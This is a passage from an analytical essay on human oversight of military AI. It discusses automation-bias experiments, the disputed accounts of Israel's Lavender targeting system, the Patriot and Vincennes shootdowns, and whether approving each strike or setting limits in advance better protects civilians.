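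These figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a lower figure does not necessarily mean fewer mistakes. A later study, *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), counted switches to wrong answers separately. It gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for practice scores, background in AI and other differences.

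This result gives some support to the view that armed forces can train people to judge machines well. However, the experiment cannot show that training made the difference, since cadets differ from other students in many ways. Participants were also looking at drawings in a voluntary survey, not defending a ship.

Cadets and civilians both failed to follow correct AI advice in about 44 to 45 per cent of trials, which the researchers treat as algorithm aversion. The true rate is probably much lower. The number of trials analysed roughly matches the number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A participant who kept a correct answer in those rounds would be counted as rejecting correct advice.

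The experiments also gave participants an AI that was wrong about half the time. A weapon that had passed its tests would err far less often, which may make its errors harder to catch. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If the radar munition's model is wrong once in a thousand signals, its supervisor may approve hundreds of correct matches before seeing a false one.

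### Lavender

The Israeli military has used a system called Lavender in Gaza to help identify suspected members of armed groups. Lavender is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon, and it is relevant here because people formally decide on each target.

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) describes how, early in the war, the army let officers adopt the Lavender system's lists without requiring them to check its reasons or the raw intelligence. One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The army reportedly knew that the system was wrong, by the army's own standards, in about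 10 per cent of cases.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 180 targets in an hour. If Lavender had wrongly marked a tenth of them, about 18 people would be approved in error unless the officer caught the mistakes. Checking that each target is a man, even if done perfectly, would catch only the women among those 18, because it does almost nothing to verify that the target is a fighter.

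Israel rejects this account. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024; last updated October 2026) describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence. The IDF states that a person's inclusion in the database cannot be the sole basis for an attack, and that an analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander must decide on each strike after assessing the expected civilian harm. In April 2024, a military spokesman also said publicly that analysts must conduct independent analysis (UPI, 2024).

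The statement mostly describes what the rules require, while the officers described what they say happened. Staff under pressure can follow demanding rules badly. But the accounts also conflict directly, since the officers said the army did not require thorough checks. Nobody outside the Israeli military appears able to settle this, because that would require records of how long reviewers spent on each target and how many targets they rejected.

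Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required in an identification. If so, the important judgment came earlier, when somebody decided how much doubt to accept. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that, if reviews were as hurried as reported, the likely reasons were automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve large numbers of targets. Only automation bias is a fault in how people respond to machines. Commanders could reduce fatigue and pressure by asking for fewer targets or assigning more analysts.

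### What the two sides conclude

People who think the law requires only a result can use this evidence to question whether human approval protects civilians. The evidence also lowers the standard a weapon would have to meet under the argument from equal performance.

But the accidents do not show that a machine alone would have done better. The Patriot system itself misclassified the aircraft, so it would have fired at them without operators too. Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter, and software that fired at every unidentified aircraft approaching the ship would also have destroyed Flight 655. Poor human performance strengthens the case for autonomous weapons only if there is also evidence that the weapons perform well.

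Those who want human control conclude that people need time, information and real power to refuse. They can also point out that a legal duty does not lapse because people often perform it badly. Some judges decide cases carelessly, but defendants still have a right to a hearing. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target supports this argument. If a force could give its analysts ten minutes for each target but gives them 20 seconds, their poor record is evidence of a breach and does not justify dropping the requirement.

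This is the better legal argument, but it does not show that people should judge at the moment of the strike. Hawley considers reliable supervision of a complex automated system to be, in many respects, "an unreasonable performance expectation". If that is right, a rule that relied on such supervision might mostly produce operators who are present but cannot help. The duty to judge would remain, and the military would have to find a point at which somebody could carry it out properly.

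### Approving each strike or setting limits beforehand

That point may come before launch. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that Aegis, Patriot, the Phalanx gun and some loitering munitions can already fire within defined conditions without a person approving each shot. The person who defines those conditions has a different task from the person who approves a strike.

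| | Approving each strike | Setting limits beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| What the person can consider | The particular target, as far as the display shows it | Test results, intelligence about the area and the likely harm |
| Time available | Often seconds or minutes | Often hours or days |
| Likely failure | Approving out of habit or misreading the data | Overlooking a situation that later arises |
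| Example | The reported Lavender reviews | A false track that met Patriot's criteria for firing |

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each catches 40 of the errors, but needs about 167 hours. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each finishes in under six hours, but catches only five errors and approves 45 wrongful strikes. A commander might instead study the test results and find that 40 of the 50 errors come from 300 proposals near a port. Excluding the port would leave ten wrongful strikes without anyone reviewing individual targets, but it would also exclude 260 genuine targets. Careful review of the remaining 700 proposals could then reduce the ten errors to about two.

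In this example, the person who never looks at a target prevents more wrongful strikes than the one who approves every target in 20 seconds. That result depends on invented numbers, but real reviewers are under pressure too. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in a US Army corps, using the Maven targeting system, matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000 people. Each person may have to handle about 100 times as many targets as before. Frequent approval also becomes a habit. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiotherapy machine that often stopped with unexplained error messages, which operators cleared by pressing a key, sometimes hundreds of times a day. When the machine really did malfunction, one operator kept restarting it and gave a patient repeated overdoses.

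Limits work only for dangers that somebody foresaw. One of the preset rules on the Vincennes labelled certain unidentified aircraft as enemies only if they were flying at 1,150 knots or more. The airliner was far too slow to meet that rule, but a fighter approaching at ordinary speed would have been too. Limits also stay fixed when circumstances change after launch. Tight limits like the ICRC's reduce this risk, and a person who can recall the munition may reduce it further. Supervising in this way would be easier than approving every strike, because the limits would leave fewer cases to watch.

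For some tasks, approving each shot is hardly possible. Hawley accepts highly automated operation against a mass attack by ballistic missiles, because such an attack could overwhelm operators who tried to control each engagement. He objects to using the same mode against aircraft in crowded airspace, where mistaken identity is much more likely.

### Conditions for better judgment

More time probably helps, but the evidence is indirect. In the nine-country experiment, participants changed their answers about 3 to 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both shorter deadlines and more hidden features, so the effect of time can't be isolated. The Vincennes crew had minutes to decide and still made a mistake while fighting another battle. A reviewer therefore needs time free from other urgent work.

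People also need information that lets them check the machine. An analyst who sees only Lavender's output has nothing to compare it with, but seeing the underlying intelligence might reveal a mistaken identity. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that designs that prompt people to verify an output independently work best, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. An explanation of why the radar munition matched a signal could therefore make its operator less careful, and a separate camera image of the transmitter might be more useful.

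Knowing the system's weaknesses also seems to help. Cadets switched their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing, while the civilians barely responded to the difference. Hawley wants crews to learn from experience when to trust a system, to practise on difficult cases and to stay in the job long enough to become expert. These recommendations come from decades of observation, not controlled trials.

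Training is not enough if the organisation pushes people towards one answer. Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, which works in much the same way. The Army favoured automatic operation and quick reactions, while the Navy assigned several sailors to identify each aircraft and warned them that parts of the system could fail. The comparison shows that armed forces can choose how much their operators question a machine. It does not show that the Navy's approach is safer overall, because both services shot down aircraft by mistake.

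The power to refuse has the least direct evidence, because participants in the experiments could reject advice without penalty. An analyst whose commander expects a certain number of targets each day may find refusing harder. Forces could test this by adding known false targets to the proposals and counting how many the reviewers reject, much as airports show security staff images of fake weapons. If reviewers rejected most of the false targets in training but approved most of them during a busy operation, the force would know that it needed fewer proposals or more reviewers.
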